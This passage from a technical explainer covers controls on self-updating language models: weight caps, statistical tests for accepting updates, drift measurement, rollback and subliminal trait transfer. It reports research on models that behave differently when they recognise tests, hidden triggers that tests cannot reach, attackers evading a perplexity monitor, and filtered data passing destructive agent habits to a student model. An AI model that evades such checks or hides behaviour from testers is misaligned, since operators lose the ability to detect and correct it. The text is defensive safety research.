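where $\delta$ lists the changes to all the weights and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to every pair of weights. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, $F$ has about $3\times10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, kept only the diagonal, which treats each weight separately, and compared the estimate with the measured divergence for random changes. The estimate was too low by a factor of 16 for the smallest changes they tested and 383 for the largest. They conclude that it can't serve as a numerical guarantee. For now, an operator who wants to know how much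 an update changed the outputs has to run both models.

### Keeping every weight inside its rounding interval

Liu and colleagues' main proposal is an unusually strict anchored cap that limits each weight separately. It relies on the compressed form in which many companies release models, where each weight is stored in 4 bits, enough to represent only 16 values. In the main format they used, software divides the weights into blocks of 64, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels multiplied by that scale.

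Rounding maps a range of weights to the same level. If three neighbouring levels are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, any weight between 0.25 and 0.40 rounds to 0.30, so the model could run with a weight of 0.33 and the compressed file would still store the code for 0.30. Liu and colleagues call such a range a *cell*. In-cell learning keeps each updated weight inside its cell, so rounding the updated weights again with the original scales gives exactly the released 4-bit codes.

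Their preferred version, CellFill, works like this:

1. Shrink each cell by 1% of its width at both ends, as a safety margin. The example cell now runs from 0.2515 to 0.3985.
2. Find the distance from the stored value to the nearer wall. Here this *room* is $0.30-0.2515=0.0485$.
3. Train two thin matrices, as in a low-rank adapter, but pass their product through a function that keeps every change smaller than the room:

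$$W'=\hat W+M\odot\tanh(s\,BA).$$

Here $\hat W$ holds the stored values, $M$ holds the room each weight has to move, $s$ is a fixed number, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If an entry of $s\,BA$ is 1, its tanh is 0.76 and the example weight becomes 0.337. Even if the entry is 1,000, the weight can't exceed 0.3485, whatever the learning rate or training data.

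After training, software rounds every weight again and compares the codes. Liu and colleagues did this for models with up to 24 billion constrained weights. The update stays in a separate file, and deleting that file restores the original release.

The cap hardly limits what a model can learn. Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models learned 83 to 99% of a set of real facts from the updates. For six of these versions, the researchers had first checked that the model didn't know the facts. After the updates, the models also correctly answered 78 to 88% of the obscure trivia questions from the PopQA dataset that they had previously got wrong.

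Liu and colleagues tested the limit directly by training all the constrained weights of a 1.7B model on 1,000 invented biographical facts, with and without it. The model recalled 58.9% of the facts with the limit and 59.3% without it. Results from three pairs of runs are compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a four-point gain from the limit. One reason for the small difference is that ordinary fine-tuning moves most weights too little to leave their rounding cells. Only 0.54% of the weights left their cells in training without the limit.

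This helps people who want to teach a model facts, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the cap to restrain the model. Liu and colleagues note that the cells aren't specific to facts and could in principle hold a change in behaviour or an update that a model directs itself, though people chose the training data in their experiments. The narrowest cells are about 8% as wide as the largest weight in their block, so the 27B model's edit of layer 8 would probably fit almost entirely inside them. The check might not cover the model's more successful timing edit at all, because 4-bit formats normally leave such small sets of parameters uncompressed. CellFill freezes parameters outside the compressed matrices, but an operator who compared only the 4-bit codes couldn't tell whether those parameters had changed.

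The updates also damaged other abilities. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. When CellFill taught the 1.7B model 66.7% of the invented facts, perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of passages unrelated to the training, rose from 28.7 to 42.3. Perplexity on Wikipedia text didn't change, but only because the researchers had mixed Wikipedia text into the training. They warn that a reader who saw only the Wikipedia result would think that learning the facts had done no damage.

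Over a sequence of six updates, scores on three common tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. On a fourth test, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the score fell by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them after the first update. Keeping weights in their cells also didn't stop the model from forgetting what it had learned in earlier updates. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from its first set of facts. Mixing a sample of the earlier material into each new round of training raised retention to 84.8%.

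Clipping reduced damage in many cases. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary adapters without a limit, then moved every weight that had left its cell back to the nearest allowed value. In all sixteen converged runs that they measured before and after clipping, the model did better on unrelated text after clipping. The benefit was largest where the adapter had drifted furthest.

Clipping failed in a run where training had diverged and the updated model was already useless. It made the model even worse, leaving it with a perplexity of 2.1 million. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 150,000. Because every weight was inside its cell after clipping, the model would have passed any check of its 4-bit codes, but asking it a single ordinary question would have revealed the problem.

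When a model keeps its updates, its weights also have less room, on average, to move before they reach a wall of their cell. Suppose the first update in the example moves the weight from 0.30 down to 0.263. The nearer wall is now only 0.012 away, compared with 0.0485 before. An equal move upwards would have left 0.062, because the weight did not start in the middle of its cell. The average of the two distances is 0.037, which is less than the original 0.0485 even though some weights gain room.

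Across four sequences of updates to 1.7B models, each update left about 78 to 85% of the room for further learning that remained before it. On 8B models, each left 64 to 72%. At 80% per update, only 11% of the original room is left after ten updates. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 1.7B model can absorb a total of 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from the first task, although one published release absorbed more than expected from the shrinking room. A model that has run out of room still passes every check but stops learning, so the operator has to track how much the model learns from each update.

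The remedy is to round the updated weights with new scales, which makes a new 4-bit file with room for further change around each stored value. Each renewal changed between 1.1 and 34.6% of the codes, depending on the settings, and lowered average test scores by about 0.8 points. Because the next update is limited by its distance from the new file, nothing keeps a series of updates close to the original release. In one sequence of nine renewals, the block scales grew by a third in total without levelling off. Renewal also didn't fully restore the ability to learn. In two six-task runs on an 8B model with a renewal after every second task, recall of a newly taught task fell from 76% to 38% and from 82% to 45%, while the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had learned from each earlier task.

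The exact guarantee had exceptions. In each of two long sequences without renewal, one weight out of 1.4 billion had left its cell after the sixth update. Storing the updated weights in a 16-bit format caused a larger failure in an 8B model, where some blocks had such small scales that rounding pushed 37,443 weights out of their cells. Storing the weights in 32 bits produced no violations. Freezing the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks also solved the problem and left almost all of the room for updates. The researchers found these errors by comparing every code after every update rather than relying on the proof alone.

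The matching file shows that a company can still recover a 4-bit release it has tested and certified. But the model people use is that release plus the update, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model.

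## Which tests should an update pass before it is kept?

Neither the size of an update nor the directions in which it changes the weights reliably predict its effect, so an operator has to test the updated model. A sensible rule is to keep an update only if the model clearly improves on problems it couldn't use while making the update, and there is evidence that it is no less safe than a fixed reference model. Checking safety takes much more testing, because the drops in safety that matter can be small or rare.

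### Comparing answers in pairs

In the paired tests that Fan and colleagues used, the old and new weights answer each of $m$ problems $n$ times with the same random seeds. For problem $i$, $d_i$ is the share of answers that the new weights get right minus the share that the old weights get right. The estimated gain and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\hat\delta)^2}.$$

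Here is an invented test with four problems and two answers to each:

| Problem | Old weights, right answers | New weights, right answers | $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The estimated gain is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is 32 points, so this test shows nothing.

A paired test, in which both versions of the model answer the same problems, is more precise because neither version can score higher by drawing easier problems. One of Fan and colleagues' paired tests used 256 problems with two answers each and had a standard error of 1.2 points. If each version had answered a separate set of 256 problems, the standard error would have been roughly 2.4 to 3.5 points, assuming an accuracy of about 19%. Separate sets would need at least four times as many problems to bring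 it down to 1.2 points.

Running the same weights with the same seeds doesn't reproduce answers exactly, so one answer that changes from wrong to right doesn't show that an edit helped. If an edit has no effect, changes in either direction are equally likely. With its final edit of layer 8, the 27B model did better on 12 practice problems and worse on 2. If that edit had no effect, the probability that at least 12 of the 14 changes would favour it is $106/16{,}384\approx0.6\%$.

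### Keeping some problems out of the model's reach

That result came from Fan and colleagues' original protocol, in which the model chose the test problems and decided alone whether to submit. The edit gained 7.3 points on the model's own tests but only 1.1 on the 490 unseen problems. The final evaluation allowed longer answers, which may explain part of the gap. But the model found the edit using practice problems, after 12 paired tests of other edits in the same session, so its estimate was probably too high.

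The outside check in the later sessions used 256 problems that the model could neither read nor use. Three of the eight sessions ended with no edit to check. These are the other five, with changes in percentage points and standard errors in brackets:

| Session | Check on reserved problems | Model's decision | Change on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 (1.2) | submitted | +0.5 |
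| 2 | +6.6 (1.5) | submitted | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrew | – |
| 6 | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrew | – |
| 8 | +2.5 (1.2) | submitted | +6.6 |

The check seems to have helped, since the model withdrew both edits that showed almost no gain. But the model could still submit an edit that failed the check, as the smaller models did with their repairs.

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on the check, but in the final evaluation one was nearly useless and the other was the best. Chance could explain some of this difference. The check also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384, and both edits were meant to help the model finish its answers. A check should use the same settings as the deployed model.

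All of these tests measured mathematics. Fan and colleagues themselves recommend that every model that results from self-editing also go through safety tests.

### Measuring a change in disposition

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a safety test that comes with a measurement of its own precision. It has three sets of questions:

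- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model turns down more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs.
- **Acceptance of oversight:** 30 questions, also in six wordings, on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests that the model should refuse.

A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not. The score is the percentage of aligned answers, and *drift* is the difference between two versions' scores.

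To find out how much scores vary by chance, Kaplan ran a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true drift is zero, so any apparent drift is a false alarm. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the test gave 2 false alarms for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. With 95% confidence intervals, you would expect about 2 in 40.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Some of the answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct. The table shows the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct answers:

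| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The smallest share that the test detected was 90% when Qwen reasoned before answering and 50% when it didn't. The 4.7-point drop at 25% was within the range of chance. With 30 questions, that comparison could reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more, and detecting a 4.7-point drop would take roughly 87 questions.

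The same weights can pass a test with reasoning on and fail it badly with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at the 75% share from 21 points to 5. Many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing a model with and without it.

A test on the subject of the training was more sensitive. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 8% of 240 new medical questions, while the model trained only on correct answers gave none. An operator can check the log to see what an update trained on, then add questions about that subject to the general ones.

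Kaplan used a model trained on correct advice as the baseline to isolate the effect of the harmful answers. But that harmless training had already lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama, and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned in advance, but they fit what Shao and colleagues found after self-training. Someone deciding whether to keep an update should compare it with the reference model, because the whole drop in refusals affects users.

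Averaging all the results into one score would also have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

Kaplan's test of harmful requests is too small to check most self-updates. The smallest drop it could detect was 11 to 23 points, but the self-trained Absolute Zero models lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on the largest refusal benchmark.

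### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and an update lowers this to 98%. That sounds minor, but it doubles the number of harmful answers. With the same chances of detection and false alarm as in the HarmBench calculation (80% and 5%), a tester needs

$$n\approx7.84\times\frac{0.99\times0.01+0.98\times0.02}{(0.99-0.98)^2}\approx2{,}300$$

prompts for each version, if the samples are independent. Smaller changes in rarer behaviour take more. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model.

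Answers to reworded versions of the same question are not fully independent, so a test that relies on rewording needs more prompts. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between these answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that upper limit, a test that would otherwise need 2,300 prompts would need about 7,000. Some studies of emergent misalignment test only eight questions, even though they ask them hundreds of times.

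A test that is too small will often find no significant loss, whether or not there is one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that avoids rewarding small tests. For each measure $r$, let $L_r$ be the lower confidence bound on the change, roughly the worst change that is still consistent with the data. The software accepts an update only if

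$$L_r\ge\delta_r\ \text{for at least one target measure, and}\quad L_r\ge-\epsilon_r\ \text{for every protected measure}.$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the smallest gain worth having and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest loss the operator will tolerate. The paper also subtracts an allowance for grading errors.

In this example, accuracy is the target, with $\delta=1$ point, and refusals are the protected measure, with $\epsilon=1$ point. A one-sided 95% bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. The edit from Fan's session 2 would pass, with a bound of $6.6-1.645\times1.5\approx4.1$. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 would both fail, with a bound of $2.5-1.645\times1.2\approx0.5$. The rule would have stopped the nearly useless edit, but also the best one, unless someone ran a larger test.

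Now suppose that both versions refuse exactly 99% of harmful requests, on separate samples of 500 prompts each. The estimated loss is zero, but the standard error is 0.63 points, so the bound is

$$0-1.645\times0.63\approx-1.04,$$

and the update narrowly fails. With 600 prompts each it would pass. This seems right for safety, because the update has to earn acceptance and a small test can't do that for it.

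### Checking an update that lasts for one answer

Test-time training leaves no time to test each update on thousands of prompts. Antonelli and colleagues propose a much quicker check for companies that let users supply training examples. The company keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the opening words of an answer that complies with the request. After every update, it measures whether the model now assigns those openings a higher probability.

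The measure is the fall in perplexity. For each private text $i$, the software calculates

$$D_i=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(i)-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(i),\qquad d_h=\frac{\text{mean of the }D_i}{\text{standard deviation of the }D_i},$$

and flags the update if $d_h$ is above a threshold. Suppose there are three texts. If their perplexities fall by 8, 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so $d_h=4$. If two fall by 3 and 2 and the other rises by 4, $d_h$ is only 0.09. Antonelli and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four models, between 0.56 and 0.91.

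On new requests, the monitor flagged every update that used harmful examples and at most 2% of those that used harmless ones. The test was fairly small, with 49 harmful and 50 harmless requests per model. A monitor that catches only 94% of harmful updates on average would still flag all 49 about 5% of the time.

All of these updates trained a LoRA adapter on a handful of examples, and the harmful examples contained the openings of compliant answers. The monitor checks for that kind of change. Training only on a plain prompt also weakened refusals in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments and needs no attacker, but they don't report how the monitor performs in that case.

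They also doubt that the monitor alone would withstand attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who learned or guessed the private texts could train the model to comply while keeping it unlikely to produce those texts. A similar set of public texts might even be enough.

Another option is to test the training procedure in advance by running it many times on typical inputs. *SGM* (2025), a paper on statistical tests for systems that modify themselves, includes this option but warns that the result applies to the average over many runs, so any single update could still be bad.

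### Why repeated testing lets bad updates through

Even a good test sometimes passes a bad update by chance. If it does so with probability $\eta$, and a model proposes $G$ bad updates, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-\eta)^G,$$

as *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) points out. With $\eta=5\%$, this is 51% after 14 bad proposals and 99.4% after 100. Fresh test data for every update doesn't help, because each test is another chance to pass.

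*SGM* gives every attempt its own share of a fixed error budget, and failed attempts use up their share too. For example, attempt $k$ could have an error rate of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The significance level is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.0005% for the hundredth. These levels add up to no more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Stricter levels require larger tests, and at the same power the hundredth attempt needs about 4.5 times as many problems as an ordinary one-sided test at 5%.

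Checking a test's results before it finishes also creates extra chances to pass. Fan and colleagues planned up to two looks at the final evaluation of session 8, so they required $p<0.0294$ at each look instead of 0.05. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a shrinking error budget with a paired test that stays valid however often someone looks. The paper doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the model chooses what to propose, and it acknowledges that such a system might reject updates forever.

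Reusing the same problems causes a different error. *PACE* (2026) reports that agents that rewrite their own prompts usually keep any change that scores higher on a small, fixed test set. Some changes score higher only because they happen to suit those problems. Suppose an operator tries 20 useless edits on a test with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best edit will appear to gain about 2.2 points on average, nearly as much as the edits from sessions 1 and 8 did on their check.

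A model can also pass a test by memorizing the answers. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* describes an extreme case in which an AI analyst gives the right answer for every stored dataset and reports an effect in every new one. It would pass the stored test perfectly but be wrong on every new dataset that contained no effect. A model that writes its own training text could do something similar by accident if test questions got into that text. An operator can reduce the risk by searching the logged training data for test questions, hiding detailed scores from the model and replacing the questions regularly.

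### Why each update needs comparing with the reference model

Safety can decline as gradually as SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages did, so comparing an update only with the previous version can miss the loss. In the case where Kaplan's self-interest test could reliably detect a drift of 8 points, its standard error was about 2.9 points. If each update causes a 1-point loss, a comparison with the previous version raises an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected with no drift. A comparison with the reference model has an 80% chance of detecting the loss after eight updates and is almost certain to detect it after 20.

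The tolerated loss $\epsilon$ should apply to the total change from the reference model, as an anchored cap on size does. If $\epsilon$ were 1 point per update, 20 updates could each pass and together lose 20 points.

Each test of an updated model should also rerun the reference model on the same server, rather than reuse the reference model's old score. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

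### What chosen prompts can't find

No test on chosen prompts can rule out behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of $10^{12}$ sequences. Testing all of them at 1,000 per second would take about 32 years, and the tester would also need to recognise the hidden behaviour. *SGM*'s statistical guarantee can't rule out such behaviour either, because it concerns the average score on a chosen distribution of test cases.

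A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results. Models drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests, and there was no drift in the condition where Qwen mentioned being tested most often (75% of cases). But none of these models had a reason to hide anything, so the results are weak evidence about a model that does.

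Tests should at least include the kind of work that the updated model will do. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat questions made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Kaplan also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

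Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's hidden states as well as its answers. In the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers, a hidden-state measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of its full shift, although the model's answers with reasoning on showed no sign of a problem. But training on correct advice alone had moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. To interpret such a reading, an operator would need to compare it with one from a similar update known to be harmless. Kaplan didn't test whether either approach works on a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

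## What does a rollback restore, and what does it leave behind?

Whatever tests an operator runs, some bad updates will pass them, so the operator also needs a way to undo updates. Reloading an earlier checkpoint restores the old weights exactly, but it doesn't recall emails the model has sent, erase notes it has saved or clean up training data it has written. In experiments, training data written by a model with unwanted behaviour has passed that behaviour on to a clean copy of the same model, even after researchers filtered the data.

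### Three ways to undo an update

| Method | What the operator must have kept | Are the old weights back exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reload a checkpoint | All the old weights (54 GB for a 27B model) | Yes |
| Detach an adapter | The original weights, with the adapter in a separate file | Yes |
| Subtract an adapter that software has merged into the weights | The adapter's two matrices | Often not |

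Subtraction can fail because of rounding. In the 16-bit format bf16, the nearest neighbours of 1.0 are 0.9961 and 1.0078. Suppose an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, and an engineer later subtracts it:

$$1.0+0.003=1.003\;\to\;1.0,\qquad 1.0-0.003=0.997\;\to\;0.9961.$$

The undo changed this weight by more than 0.003, even though the merge had not changed it. Errors this small probably seldom affect behaviour. But the file's fingerprint no longer matches the reference model's, so the operator has a model that nobody has tested and cannot quickly confirm that the rollback worked. Logging the changed bits avoids this problem, as does keeping updates in a separate file, as Liu and colleagues do.

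If training will continue after the rollback, restoring only the weights isn't enough. Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of recent gradients, usually along with a more precise copy of every weight. RadixArk puts this at 12 bytes per weight, or 324 GB for a 27B model. Suppose each step keeps 90% of the old average, and a faulty update left an average of 1.0 for some weight. If an engineer reloads the weights but not the averages, and the new gradients are zero, the average is still 0.35 after ten steps. During those steps, the optimiser keeps moving the weight in the same direction as the faulty update. An update that begins with a fresh optimiser doesn't have this problem.

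### Removing one update from the middle

Suppose a model has kept ten updates, and auditors trace some harm to the third. Returning to the checkpoint saved after the second also discards the seven later updates, which may have been useful. Subtracting only the third update's weight change may not undo all its effects, because the later updates started from weights that already included it.

In a simple example, each update moves a single weight halfway to a target, the value that best fits that update's training data. After update 2, the weight is 4. Update 3, the bad one, has a target of 12 and moves the weight to 8. Update 4 has a target of 6 and moves it to 7.

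| What the operator does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 7 |
| Subtracts update 3 afterwards | 3 |
| Returns to update 2 | 4 |
| Returns to update 2 and recalculates update 4 | 5 |

Update 4 lowered the weight by 1 because update 3 had pushed it too high. If the weight had been at 4, the same data would have raised it by 1. Subtracting update 3 removes the error but keeps the correction for it, which leaves the weight further from 6 than any of the alternatives would. Detaching one adapter from a stack of ten causes the same problem, even though the base weights are intact.

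*Machine unlearning* is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The exact method is to retrain without that data, which here means returning to update 2 and redoing updates 4 to 10. For SEAL, at 45 seconds or less per self-edit, that takes about five minutes. For a long reinforcement-learning run, it could take as long as the original training. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) contrasts retraining with removing an agent's notes, which an operator can simply delete. It recommends measuring how much effort it takes to detect and undo a bad update, alongside the benefit of good ones.

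Approximate unlearning takes less compute than retraining. It trains the current model to stop producing what it learned from the bad data, for instance by reversing the usual gradient steps on that data. Proofs that the result is close to a retrained model exist mainly for models much simpler than language models. A language model that no longer repeats a password in tests might still reveal it when someone words the question differently, or after more training. Unlearning also requires knowing what to remove, so it offers little help with a side effect that nobody has identified.

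An operator can also try to remove the fault with further training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one of 12 combinations of subject and task, then on good answers in another. In most cases the second round reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, whichever combination had caused them. Shao and colleagues, however, only partly repaired their self-trained models with a short round of safety training.

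### What survives a perfect restoration

Restoring the earlier weights doesn't reverse anything the model did with the updated ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends *compensating transactions* for changes to outside systems, meaning a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. No second action can unsend an email or recover a deleted file that had no backup. The paper advises operators to identify irreversible actions before enabling an update, and to control those actions more strictly.

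In robots, the damage may be physical. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that an accepted update can take a machine into situations its recovery routines were never designed for. An update could therefore disable the procedure meant to undo it.

Notes and memory files also survive a rollback of the weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked web agents that ran on seven models and built up experience from earlier tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose over time, and none of the agents returned to its initial level of safety. Reloading the weights would leave that experience in place, so the operator also needs a snapshot of the memory from the same date. Restoring the snapshot deletes anything useful the agent has learned since then. The old weights may also have to work with tools and file formats that have since changed.

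After a rollback, copies of the faulty weights may remain on other servers, in backups or with anyone who has downloaded them. In Irregular's experiment, one retrained model powered both an application and the agent that maintained it, so a rollback would have had to reach both.

Cached computations are easier to overlook. Serving software stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, which depend on the weights, to avoid processing the whole text again at every turn. If an engineer restores the weights but leaves the cache, the restored model continues from values that the faulty one computed. Clearing the cache solves this, but the software must then process the open conversations again.

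### Requests in progress

Suppose a model has written 600 tokens of a 1,000-token answer when the operator restores the old weights. Miles, RadixArk's training software, has three options for requests that are under way during a weight change:

- **Abort:** the software stops the request.
- **Leave in place:** the request stays where it is during the change and then carries on. Unless the software recomputes the cache, the last 400 tokens build on values from the faulty version.
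- **Retract:** the software takes the request back and resumes it with the new weights. This is the default.

Miles allows for outputs that mix several weight versions. It measures the age of each group of outputs from the oldest version that produced any part of it. If versions 41, 42 and 43 produced the parts and the trainer is now at version 44, the group counts as three versions old. This rule is also sensible for a safety rollback, since one sentence from the faulty version may be enough to do harm.

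Aborting seems the safest choice after a bad update, because the user can ask again and get an answer written entirely by the restored model, but it isn't always available. Miles doesn't allow abort mode with its *session server*, which keeps the history of multi-step tasks, because the server can't handle losing a history halfway through. Miles handles practice attempts during training, so a mixed output there mostly affects the training data, whereas in a public service the user may already have read the first 600 tokens.

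### How many answers a bad update affects

The number of affected answers depends mainly on how long the faulty version runs. Let $T$ be the time between audits, $D$ the delay from the start of an audit until the old weights are back, and $\lambda$ the number of requests per hour. If the next audit finds the fault, the most answers that the faulty version can give is

$$N_{\max}=(T+D)\,\lambda .$$

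Suppose a model is audited daily, answers 10,000 requests an hour, and is rolled back six hours after an audit catches a bad update. It can give up to 300,000 answers with the bad update in place. If the update is equally likely to arrive at any time, it runs for an average of 12 hours before the next audit, and the average falls to 180,000 answers.

Audits also miss things. If each one finds the fault with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average becomes

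$$\bar N=\Big[T\Big(\frac1p-\frac12\Big)+D\Big]\lambda .$$

For $p=0.5$ this is 420,000 answers, and for $p=0.1$ it is 2.3 million. A rare fault can therefore do more damage than an obvious one because it runs longer.

Reloading the weights is a small part of the delay between a fault and recovery. RadixArk measured about 53 seconds to send new weights for a trillion-parameter model to the machines that run it, and about 7 seconds with a faster method. Detecting the fault and deciding what to do will normally take much longer.

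Frequent audits help when safety declines gradually. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three instruction-tuned models through two kinds of self-training, one of them Absolute Zero. The models refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests at the start, but their refusal rates fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps.

Suppose a model in use takes 200 steps a day and loses 17.5 points at a steady rate. Training stops when the daily audit begins, but the model keeps answering during the six-hour delay. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the number of extra harmful answers is

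$$240\times0.0875+60\times0.175\approx32,$$

where 240 and 60 are the harmful requests before and during the delay. With an audit every 12 hours, the total at the first rollback is

$$120\times0.04375+60\times0.0875\approx11.$$

Halving the interval cuts the harm by two thirds, because the faulty model runs for less time and declines less. This assumes that the earlier audit can detect the smaller decline.

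### Training data that carries a fault

After a rollback, an operator may want to retrain the model on logs from the lost period. The faulty version wrote some of that text, and removing the harmful parts may not be enough to keep the fault from returning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

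Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a close copy of the original design:

1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers, until it has 10,000 valid ones.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on those numbers without the prompt about wolves.
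4. They ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite animal, 100 times each.

With a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In a simplified version, each model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, that start at zero. The model's number output is $x+0.5y$, and $y$ alone determines how much it likes wolves. Training has moved the teacher to $(0,1)$, so its number output is 0.5. The student's output is 0, and one gradient step toward the teacher's output, with step size 1, moves the student to $(0.5, 0.25)$. The student now likes wolves a little, although it was trained only on a number. In an unrelated network whose number output is $x-0.5y$, the same training step would lead to $(0.5,-0.25)$ and a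 slight dislike of wolves.

More generally, let $\Delta$ be the small change that made the teacher, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's outputs takes a step $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0 .$$

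The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the data.

Shared starting weights turn out to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested pairs of small models with 160 million weights each, again with numbers and animals. They counted the students that liked the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

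| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

When the student instead wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage.

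Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, the 50.4% fell to 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also fell to 12.9% when they tested the rank-32 student without the standard system prompt used in its training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw animal preferences transfer only with low-rank training. They found that the student mostly learns one direction in its hidden states, close to the direction in which the system prompt had shifted the teacher's hidden states. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. The disagreement over full fine-tuning offers little reassurance about SEAL, which trains adapters.

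Agents can pass on dangerous habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or preparing reports. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word like "remove" or "clear", and trained a student model on the rest.

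On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student whose teacher preferred reversible actions did so 6.9% of the time, so part of the increase came from learning to write short plans that call for immediate action. In a simulation where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control.

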